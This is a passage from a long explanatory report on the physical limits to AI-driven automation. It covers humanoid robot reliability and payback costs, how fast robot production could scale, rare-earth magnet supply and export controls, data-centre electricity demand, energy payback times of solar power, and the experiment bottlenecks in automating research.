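- Agility counts more than 65,000 operating hours for its Digit robots at nine customer sites, according to Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes*. It plans for the next model to work up to 22 hours a day.

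City News Service adds that the Kuavo's average time between failures has "met required standards", but gives neither the time nor the standard. Agility's hours are the most encouraging of these results, but they come from the manufacturer and don't include a count of repairs, so the fleet could be reliable or could need frequent repairs.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

In her debate with Binder, Cotra asked whether humanoid robots do so little useful work because of bad bodies or bad brains. She leans towards brains, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. Binder agrees. He writes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance because the machines could neither see nor think.

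One way to tell whether hardware or software is holding a robot back is to let a person control it. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says that people were apparently steering them, so the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not. Binder makes the same argument using remote manipulators, and adds that people have built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles.

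Factory experience also suggests that control is a large part of the problem. When the Kuavo robots arrived, their hands could not hold the parts steadily. Fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated changes to the grip force and software. At a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, Understanding AI's reporter watched a Galbot robot take around 40 seconds to put each box into a chute, and the company had to retrain it for every new product. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. Physical Intelligence's robots completed ten of Holson's fifteen "Olympic" challenges, but they succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts and almost always took four to ten times as long as a person. The improvement that Market Business News reported in Figure's home trials came from training data alone.

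Lee blames robots' bodies, because he thinks today's robot hands are far less capable than human ones. Elon Musk has some sympathy with this view. Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026) reports that he told investors Tesla's hand and forearm were "an incredibly difficult engineering challenge". But robot hands have improved, and Hindustan Times says that the best now match or exceed the dexterity of human hands, though they remain much less sensitive.

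Lee's argument about endurance and repair is stronger. He says a prototype may run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. He compares humanoids with Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin margins slowed their spread, but says he doesn't know.

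Remote-control demonstrations can't answer this objection, because pouring drinks for an evening doesn't test whether a robot's elbows will last a year. Binder also concedes that remote manipulators were worth using only where a person could not be present. There, they could be the best choice even if they were slow and expensive.

Poor control therefore seems the better explanation for how few jobs humanoids can do today. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Hindustan Times, found that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, so most buyers have not yet needed robots that last. Endurance will matter much more once the software is good enough for full-time work. Even then, frequent breakdowns need not rule out full automation. If each robot broke down once a week and another robot took eight hours to repair it, repairs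 would take up about 5 percent of the fleet's time. Lee accepts that an AI could keep a thousand robots repaired, but he thinks it would need tens of millions, and making spare parts for that many would require a separate industry.

### Machines that don't look human

Robots avoid many of these problems if they don't have to look like people. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* points out that wheels use less energy than legs, are easier to make and carry more weight. The Reflex robot has a wheeled base and arms that end in pincers. Agility's next Digit keeps its legs but will have interchangeable tools at the ends of its arms. In the warehouses of the British grocer Ocado, robots with no human features roll across a grid and pack orders. A fixed arm can finish a loading cycle in as little as 10 seconds, while the Kuavo takes 35 to 40.

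The main argument for human-shaped robots is that existing buildings were designed for people. UnHerd gives stairs, ladders and scaffolding as examples. Centrum.cz notes that most car plants were designed around people, and that rebuilding one for conventional automation often costs more than the robots. City News Service adds that small manufacturers change their production too often to keep refitting a fixed robot arm. The French carmaker Renault already has 11,000 conventional robots and plans to have 350 humanoids at work by the end of 2027.

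Lee expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids, with a robot bolted to the floor doing 90 percent of a job while a person brings it boxes of parts. This would greatly raise output but still require people, so he watches humanoid production for signs of full automation. Cotra thinks specialised robots could also do much of the remaining work. Her view should hold better in new factories, where builders can replace the person with a conveyor or design parts that are easy to grip. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy" that humanoids could directly replace human workers within decades, but his argument hardly applies to factories that never had human workers.

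### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and does the job of a person who costs $30 an hour. It would save $5,040 over a 168-hour week and pay for itself in about six weeks. The price is plausible. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), though some of the drop may reflect a shift to smaller models. *AGILOped* (2025), a design for a research robot, uses complete joint units that cost $545 each. Thirty would cost about $16,000, roughly half of Binder's price.

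His other assumptions are optimistic. A more general formula is

weeks to pay back = *P* / [*h* · (*s* · *w* − *c*)]

Here *P* is the price, *h* the hours worked each week, *s* the robot's speed compared with a person's, *w* the hourly wage and *c* the running cost per hour. The Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in 15, so *s* is about 0.4. Two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, make *h* 80. If the robot breaks down once every 168 working hours and each repair costs $1,000, *c* is about $6.

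| Assumptions (wage of $30 an hour) | Payback time |
|---|---|
| $30,000 robot, 168 hours a week, human speed, no repairs | 6 weeks |
| The same, but 80 hours a week | 13 weeks |
| Also at 40 percent of human speed | 31 weeks |
| Also with $6 an hour for repairs | 63 weeks |
| Also with a price of $150,000 | 6 years |

The last row is closest to present conditions. Centrum.cz cites a study that puts the price of a complete humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna, roughly $100,000 to $230,000. A $150,000 robot would have to work for 25,000 hours to earn back its price, and no published trial shows one lasting nearly that long. The same study forecasts that the price will fall to around $60,000 by the end of the decade.

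Speed matters most in this calculation. Repairs at $6 an hour barely affect Binder's fast robot, which would still pay for itself in between seven and eight weeks. The same repairs would use up half of the slow robot's savings, or nearly all of them if each repair cost $2,000. A $30,000 robot that reached human speed would pay for itself in 16 weeks, even if it worked 80 hours a week and needed $6 an hour in repairs. Wages matter too, because where workers cost $10 an hour, the slow robot would save $4 an hour but need $6 in repairs, so it would never pay for itself. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) projects operating costs of only $2 an hour. If that is right and robots become about as fast as people, they could realistically pay for themselves in a few months, and demand for them would be very high.

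### Factories and parts

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, examines how quickly manufacturers could meet such demand. It estimates production in 2025 and its recent growth as follows.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
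| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend has roughly continued. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, doubling every seven months or so. These counts are rough, since its 2025 figure for China is higher than Epoch's for the whole world. Growing fast from a tiny base is also easy, and Denain and Rivière doubt that a trend based on research and marketing purchases is much of a guide to future demand. Tesla has found starting production harder than it hoped. In July 2026 it was still installing its first Optimus production lines and gave investors no production figure, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

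To estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became useful, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the growth of American and European artillery shell production from almost nothing to 1.7-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would let production of quadruped robots double every five to eight months, and production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots double every 10 to 16 months.

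These cases don't settle how fast robot production could grow. Synthetic rubber production in America went from flat to 4.65-fold annual growth, yet building the industry still took four years. Robot production could grow faster than wartime production did, because demand for machines that can replace most manual workers might exceed anything in the wartime record. It could also grow more slowly, because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks.

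Building new factories would delay the start of production. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months achievable in China if cost is not a constraint. Western countries usually need two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. The floor space estimate assumes that Agility's factory meets its production target, which is at least 20 times its current output. But the estimate implies about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars, which seems reasonable because the robots are much smaller than cars.

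Most parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Gearboxes are the main exception. Factories make about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. Epoch's reference robot needs six of the former and four of the latter, so either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run short at about 1.25 million robots, and servo motors at 4.5 million. All these limits assume that humanoid makers get the entire world supply, which other industries also need.

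The reference robot has only simple hands. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and that designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain-wave gears, existing production would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids. Simple grippers would avoid the extra reducers, and a wheeled base would also remove the need for planetary gearboxes in the legs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that estimates of demand for robot parts are "inherently speculative" because makers use different parts and publish little data.

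Reducers should be much easier to scale up than chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres rather than nanometres, their makers don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are expanding aggressively. The German company Schaeffler plans to begin making strain-wave gears for humanoids at scale in 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. According to The Robot Report, it makes them by metal forming and has supplied more than 2 million such gearboxes over ten years. Figure claims that its suppliers could provide 3 million actuators, enough for 100,000 robots, over four years. Denain and Rivière expect world reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

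Their forecast for 2030 depends on such a surge arriving at the end of 2027, when robots would suddenly become able to do most manual work. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer production grows aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands. The forecast also assumes that people run the whole expansion, and excludes help from robots that build robots.

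### From 16,000 humanoids to 10 million

Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is a 625-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027. At nine months throughout, the delay formula gives

0.75 years × 9.3 ≈ 7 years

so production would reach 10 million in about 2032. A six-month doubling time would shorten the wait to less than five years, and a twelve-month one would lengthen it to more than nine. Reaching 10 million by the end of 2030, the top of Epoch's plausible range, would mean doubling every six and a half months or so from 2025 onwards. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI that can do all human cognitive work. That fits Epoch's more optimistic figures, provided that several years of growth have already taken place when such AI arrives.

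When production doubles every nine months, all the robots ever made amount to about 13 months of current output. The world would then have 11 million humanoids. Working around the clock at human speed, they could replace about 46 million people who work 40 hours a week. If they worked 80 hours a week at 40 percent of human speed, they would replace 9 million. If matching a human brain takes as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate, today's AI chips could already do the thinking of about 330 million workers.

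Short robot lifespans would matter less during such rapid growth than Lee's argument suggests. If robots lasted two years, replacements would take only 16 percent of production, because factories would have made far fewer robots two years earlier. If they lasted one year, replacements would take 40 percent. Once growth slowed, however, a fleet of a billion robots with two-year lifespans would need 500 million replacements every year.

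### Magnets and export controls

Compact robot motors depend on strong permanent magnets, usually made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the 17 metals known as rare earths. Magnet makers often add small amounts of two others, dysprosium and terbium, so that the magnets keep their strength when the motor gets hot. Weaker magnets can be made without rare earths, but a motor that uses them has to be larger and heavier to produce the same torque.

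Dependence on one country for most of the supply of magnets is probably a bigger difficulty than the quantity needed. China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Its share of finished magnets is even higher. If each humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets, building 10 million a year would take 30,000 tonnes, and the world already makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year.

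Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The rule, which remains in force, also covers magnets made from them, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) explains. In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, which added five elements and some battery materials. Foreign companies would also have needed Chinese permission to export goods made abroad containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths.

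China suspended the October measures in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The wider trade truce ends on the same day. The two countries are negotiating an extension, but in late November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). A separate suspension, which runs to 27 January, covers stricter reviews of US-bound exports of graphite, a material used in batteries.

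Licences can restrict supply even during a truce. China's state-run Global Times reported that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 percent in the first half of 2026. In November, American officials were still urging China to keep its promises on rare earths. China's commerce ministry had said in October that it was ready to keep approving licences for Europe.

A cut-off would affect where companies make robots more than how many the world makes, at least at first. China already produces most humanoids and would still have its own magnets. Manufacturers in America and Europe would have to use up their stocks, redesign their motors or wait for new mines and refineries, which usually take years to build. Some might buy complete joints or robots from China, if it still allowed those exports.

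## Reliable energy

A power supply is reliable if it delivers as much electricity as its users need, when they need it, at a steady voltage and frequency. Engineers often measure this by availability, *A*, the share of the year in which the supply works. The time lost each year is

(1 − *A*) × 8,760 hours

A supply with 99.9 percent availability is down for 8.8 hours a year, one with 99.99 percent for 53 minutes, and one with 99.999 percent for about five minutes. An American household typically loses power for about two hours a year, and longer if there is a major storm. These totals don't show how the failures are spread over time. Five minutes could be one blackout or 300 one-second dips, and the dips would be far worse for some users.

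### What a power cut does

A program that trains an AI model saves its progress at intervals, and after a stop it restarts from the last saved copy. Suppose it saves every hour and takes half an hour to restart. A one-second power dip that stops the chips then wastes an hour on average, half of it in repeated work. If the program runs on 100,000 chips that each rent for $2.50 an hour, that hour costs $250,000. Fifty such dips would waste 50 hours, although the power would be off for less than a minute in total.

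Training tolerates interruptions fairly well, because chips fail so often that the software has to allow for it. Meta counted 419 unexpected stops in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, but still spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training.

A chip fab is much more sensitive to power cuts because its vacuum pumps, furnaces and air filters have to run continuously, and a wafer that stops halfway through a step is often scrap. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut hit the flash memory plants at Yokkaichi in Japan, and production took about a month to return to normal. Because wafers take so long to make, a bad outage can destroy months of work.

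Aluminium smelters pass a current through molten salt at about 960 °C, and the same current keeps the salt molten. They can usually go without power for an hour or two, but after four or five hours the contents start to freeze. This happened at the Portland smelter in Australia in December 2016, and the restart took months. Reheating has to be slow, or the linings crack. Binder allows one to two weeks for warming up new high-temperature plants.

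Many other loads can wait. Pumps can fill a reservoir at any hour, a mine can crush ore when power is plentiful, and robots with swappable batteries can keep working as long as there are enough charged packs. Training can pause without losing work if the operator gets a few minutes' warning. A model that controls a robot or answers customers has to keep running, though another data centre may be able to take over.

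AI systems without human helpers would also have to restore power themselves after an outage. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout operators first start a few that can do so without the grid, such as hydroelectric dams, and then reconnect the grid piece by piece. People still do nearly all repairs to storm-damaged lines. Robots could do this work only if they had charged batteries and a way to communicate while the grid was down.

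### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. Consumption by data centres built for AI rose by 50 percent. The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so all data centres used about 1.5 percent of it.

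In April 2026, the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises that forecast to 1,000 TWh and attributes about three-quarters of the growth in data centres' electricity use to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI's share of that growth averages about 44 gigawatts over the year. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, 44 gigawatts could run enough of Binder's servers to do the thinking of roughly 480 million workers, or about 5 million at the high end of Carlsmith's range.

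Data centres are difficult for a grid mainly because each one is so large. The IEA puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts and a large AI centre at more than 100, and the largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households. An AI data centre's load can also change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, when thousands of chips finish a calculation together and wait for the next. At a one-gigawatt site, that is like a medium-sized power station switching on or off. A grid has to match supply and demand continuously to keep its frequency steady, so the IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, partly to absorb these swings.

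Robots would eventually need a great deal of power as well. A billion robots drawing one kilowatt each, as Binder assumes, would use 8,760 TWh a year, or 27 percent of present world generation. The factories, mines and smelters in a fast-growing automated economy would add to this demand. The agency estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. But it assumes that the growth comes mostly from office-based services in rich countries, so its estimate provides little guidance about full automation.

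### Why new supply takes years

A new data centre needs spare generating capacity, lines that can carry the power, and transformers to bring the voltage down. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives timelines of two to six years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, and lists them alongside shortages of memory and chip packaging.

Before connecting a large user, a grid operator has to check that no line or substation would overload, even if another part of the grid failed. Any that would overload must be strengthened first. The number of applications slows this process. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can currently supply at their peak, according to Asianet Newsable. Developers won't build all of them, but an operator can't easily tell which applications are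 serious.

Developers also tend to reserve more power than they use at first. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts. Average consumption in 2025 was only about 55 gigawatts, partly because owners fill their buildings with servers gradually. Some of the power developers are queuing for will therefore go unused for years.

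Equipment makers also have order backlogs. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and turbine blades are particularly scarce. The blades must withstand gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and only a few firms can cast them. Large transformers are also hard to produce quickly because manufacturers build most of them to order.

Transmission lines usually take longest, because they cross many properties and need permission along the whole route. Tom's Hardware reports that renewable power plants take one to five years to complete and that transmission lines take three to five times as long. If a solar farm takes two years to build, its line could therefore take six to ten. Local opposition adds to the delay. Many residents blame data centres for higher electricity bills, although the agency says its analysis doesn't yet show a clear relationship between the two.

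AI could shorten some of the delays in expanding the power supply. It could run grid connection studies in hours, prepare permit applications and help operators get more out of existing lines. Projects would still need landowners' consent and foundries to cast turbine blades.

The IEA suggests connecting data centres sooner if they accept a less reliable connection and cut their demand when the grid is short of power. A data centre that shut down for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6 percent of its computing time, much less than it would lose by waiting even a month for a full connection. A 2025 Texas law makes part of this compulsory by requiring the largest new users to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency.

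With these constraints, the agency expects electricity use by AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or double about every 3.2 years. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take over ten years. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 alone. More efficient chips can close part of the gap, but if chip production keeps growing at close to that rate, the power supply will have to grow faster than the agency expects or some chips will go unused.

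### Paying more for power

The best reason to think that the shortage of electricity for AI won't last is that electricity is a small part of AI's cost. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips earns about $140,000 a year in rent and that electricity takes 3.8 percent of this, or about $5,300. If power cost three times as much, it would still take only 11 percent. Leaving the server unplugged for a month would cost its owner nearly $12,000 in lost rent, more than the price of two years' electricity. Companies that own such servers should therefore be willing to pay almost any normal price to get power sooner.

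Many data centre operators plan to generate their own electricity. If a gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt, a 12-kilowatt server needs $30,000 worth of plant, compared with $425,000 for the server and its share of the building. However, a data centre that runs off the grid needs its own backup for every breakdown, because it can't draw on the grid's hundreds of generators. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the load.

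For example, suppose a site needs 100 megawatts from 10-megawatt generators, each of which is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Generators installed | Extra capacity | Hours a year below full power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 3,500 |
| 12 | 20% | 170 |
| 13 | 30% | 27 |
| 14 | 40% | 4 |
| 15 | 50% | 0.5 |

Five spare generators turn a very poor supply into a good one, unless something stops all the generators together, such as a loss of gas. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells, pipelines and power stations at the same time. Fuel supply can also fail on a much larger scale. The Strait of Hormuz had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day before the 2026 disruption to shipping, which the agency describes as the largest energy supply shock in history.

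Even with 70 percent extra capacity, the gas plant would raise the cost per server by only $51,000, or 12 percent. The argument is therefore sound on cost, but it is less convincing on speed, because data centres buy turbines from the same few manufacturers as everyone else. An AI company can outbid a utility for a turbine, but this doesn't increase the total supply. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but output rises only after they have built and staffed new production lines.

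Tom's Hardware reports about 180 gigawatts of on-site power planned or under construction in the United States. In April, the agency's satellite images showed that about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building. The agency then expected only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be running worldwide by 2030. Another 120 gigawatts of data centres should open by that year, so on-site gas might supply an eighth to a quarter of the new capacity. Solar panels and batteries avoid the wait for turbines but need much more land.

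### Energy payback time

Even if robots could build as many power stations as the economy needed, without permits, building them would still take energy. The energy payback time, *T*, is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose an economy runs entirely on such panels and uses all their output to make more. Each day's output is enough to make a tenth more panels, so capacity grows at a rate of 1/*T*, or 0.1 a day. It can't grow faster on its own energy, even if labour, land and machines are free. If new panels contribute as soon as they are ready, capacity doubles in about 0.69 × *T*, or seven days.

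In practice, most energy goes to other uses, and old equipment wears out. If producers put a fraction *f* of their output into new energy equipment, and the equipment lasts *L* years, capacity grows at roughly

*f*/*T* − 1/*L*

With a payback time of one year, a life of 25 years and a tenth of output reinvested, growth is 6 percent a year. An economy can grow faster than 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time, for a while if it has another source of energy, as when coal-powered factories make solar panels. The limit applies once the panels have to power their own expansion.

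In a later part of his series, Binder estimates these payback times from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work, that factories run almost around the clock, and that nobody has to maintain equipment that exists only for human workers. With today's mix of energy sources, oil and gas extraction would take about 40 days to produce enough to replace its own capital, and power generation would take about 30.

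If the whole economy ran on electricity from present-day solar farms, its growth rate could not exceed 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 with today's energy sources. (These are continuous rates; 0.48 adds up to about 62 percent over twelve months.) Solar power generation has a payback time of 1.57 years, which alone limits growth to 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year, and the other industries' needs lower the limit to 0.48. Energy matters less in the fossil-fuelled case, where making it free would raise the limit only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the economy would then run short of machine tools and steel.

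Studies that add up the energy used to make a solar farm usually find that the farm takes about a year to generate that much energy. Estimates from input-output tables are less precise, because the tables track dollars and average many products together, but they count purchases all the way back through the supply chain. Both methods give roughly the same payback time, which is long enough to slow an economy that could otherwise double in months.

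Fossil fuels would not solve the energy constraint for long. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would run short when the stock of buildings and machines reached around eight to ten times today's level. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

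### Batteries and nuclear power

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's series, compares energy sources in more detail. It uses different assumptions, including separate cost projections for each kind of power plant, so its growth rates can be compared with each other but not with the 0.48 and 1.15 above.

| Energy source (costs projected for 2030) | Maximum growth a year |
|---|---|
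| Fossil fuels, present extraction costs | 0.79 |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 |
| Wind | 0.65 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 |

Adding four hours of battery storage to solar power lowers the growth limit by a third and makes the supply somewhat steadier, but still not reliable. A four-hour battery can deliver its full power for four hours. If its full power only matches the load, it will be empty by about ten in the evening. If its full power matches the panels' output at noon, typically around four times their average output, it can supply a load equal to that average for 16 hours and get through most nights. Neither battery would last through a cloudy week. Winter is worse still, because German solar farms produce less than a fifth as much in December as in June.

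Binder says that a real grid would mix several sources, and that he has not modelled the storage, transmission and backup it would need. A mix could be better than any single source in the table, since wind often blows at night and in winter. Solar power alone would probably support less growth than the figure of 0.45 implies, except in sunny places near the equator.

Factories could shut down at night instead of buying batteries, but idle machines also slow growth. In the same model with fossil fuels, running plants at today's intensity instead of almost continuously lowers the limit from 0.79 to 0.56, as large a reduction as the batteries cause.

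Nuclear reactors run day and night in any weather, so their figure of 0.50 looks better than solar's, but it leaves out construction time. In a six-year project, the average piece of equipment sits idle for about three years. Capital growing at 0.50 a year would multiply about 4.5-fold in that time, so tying it up in an unfinished reactor is extremely expensive. Small factory-built reactors might shorten the wait, but nobody yet makes them in large numbers.

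### A solar grid built to last a year

Today's solar panels take so much energy to make partly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubled every few months would have little need for panels that last that long, since nearly all its panels would be new. Binder therefore asks how little energy it would take to build a complete solar power system that had to last only one year.

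His panel is a plastic film that a machine unrolls over the ground and fastens with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. The film contains two layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. One layer captures visible light and the other captures near-infrared.

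The payback time follows from a few numbers. At a sunny site, each square metre receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. With 25 percent efficiency and a further fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 watts. Making it takes 4.08 MJ, so the panel alone repays its energy in

4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. Cables, voltage converters, transmission lines and storage take much more energy than the film itself. For storage, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, but the ore costs almost nothing.

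| Distance to the user | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because the line can carry a steady current all day. Without storage, the line has to handle the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power. At 1,000 kilometres, the distance Binder uses for his main estimate, lines and other electrical equipment account for nearly two-thirds of the energy.

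More efficient factories could cut the payback time from 10.4 days to 3.4 at best, because making metals and plastics from raw materials takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the technology. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice that minimum. Binder gets most of his improvement by using less material.

The factories that make the equipment also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy, a smelter spreads that cost over decades of production, but in a very fast-growing one most smelters are only weeks old. The payback time therefore gets longer as growth speeds up. In Binder's main case it is *T* + *S* · *g*, where *T* is 10.4 days, *g* is the growth rate per day, and *S* is 154 square days, a measure of how much energy the factories embody. Growth cannot exceed one divided by this time, so at the limit

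*g* · (*T* + *S* · *g*) = 1

The solution is 0.054 a day, compared with 0.096 if the factories were free. Even then, electricity output could double in about two weeks.

These results depend on several things that don't exist yet:

- perovskite cells that manufacturers can produce on an enormous scale and that survive a year outdoors
- enough robots to build and install everything as quickly as materials arrive
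- factories close to one another, so that materials spend little time in transit
- a battery catalyst that lasts a year, when tests so far have run for only hundreds of hours

Binder tested some of these. The shortest doubling time stays within about a month with twelve days of delay at every step of the supply chain, and is about a month if the factories need as much capital as today's. But he published the design online without peer review, and relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude to help develop it and to estimate the factories' size and construction time. An error in one component would matter little, since the energy is spread over dozens of them, but a missing component or a film that fails after two months of wind and rain could matter much more.

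The design doesn't fully solve the problem of reliability either. Binder budgets enough energy to build about 12 hours of battery storage, which would cover a night but not bad weather. Adding three more days of storage, at the same energy per hour stored, would add about 11 days to the payback time, doubling it to around three weeks, and the grid would need extra panels to recharge the batteries. The payback time would still be many times shorter than that of today's solar farms.

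Materials look like a bigger difficulty than energy once growth slows. Replacing the whole system every year would use only about 3 percent of its output, slightly less than the share needed to replace a conventional solar farm every 25 years. But supplying 18 terawatts, about what the world uses now, would take an area at least the size of Sweden and 45 million tonnes of film a year. The perovskite in that film would contain about a third of the world's known caesium reserves and a quarter of its iodine reserves. Without recycling, those caesium reserves would run out in about three years. Binder notes that seawater contains plenty of iodine and that designs without caesium should be possible.

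He presents the two-week doubling time as a limit set by energy alone, and thinks robots, vehicles and chips may well slow growth further because their supply chains are much longer. His calculation is a strong argument that physics allows an energy payback time of less than a year, but it provides almost no evidence about how soon anyone could build such a system.

Long transmission lines are a problem both in Binder's design, where they use the most energy, and on today's grids, where they take the longest to build. Moving electricity users closer to where power is generated would help in both cases. Data centres are the easiest to move, because they need little besides electricity, cooling and a fibre-optic cable, and a slightly slower reply rarely matters. Smelters and chip fabs also need ore, chemicals and spare parts, so moving them to a desert would mean building roads, railways and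 water supplies.

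## Automating research and development

A research project starts with an idea. Researchers then design an experiment to test it, run the experiment, measure the results, and analyze them to decide what to try next. Most projects repeat this cycle many times. An AI model with enough computing power could supply ideas, designs and analysis in any field, but the equipment needed for experiments and measurements varies by field.

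| Step | Improving AI software | Chemistry, biology and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and design | Chips to run the AI researcher | The same |
| Experiment | Chips to train and test trial models | Robots, materials, and furnaces, cell cultures or test rigs |
| Measurement | Very little, because programs log their own results | Instruments such as microscopes, X-ray machines and DNA sequencers |
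| Analysis | Chips | Chips |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) therefore expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development. Moderna, for example, settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the time in between.

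### Chips for thinking and chips for experiments

To test an idea for training language models with less computing power, a researcher trains one small model with the change and another without it, compares them, and repeats the test at a larger scale if the result looks good. An AI could write the code in minutes, but it would still have to wait for the training runs, which use a lot of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

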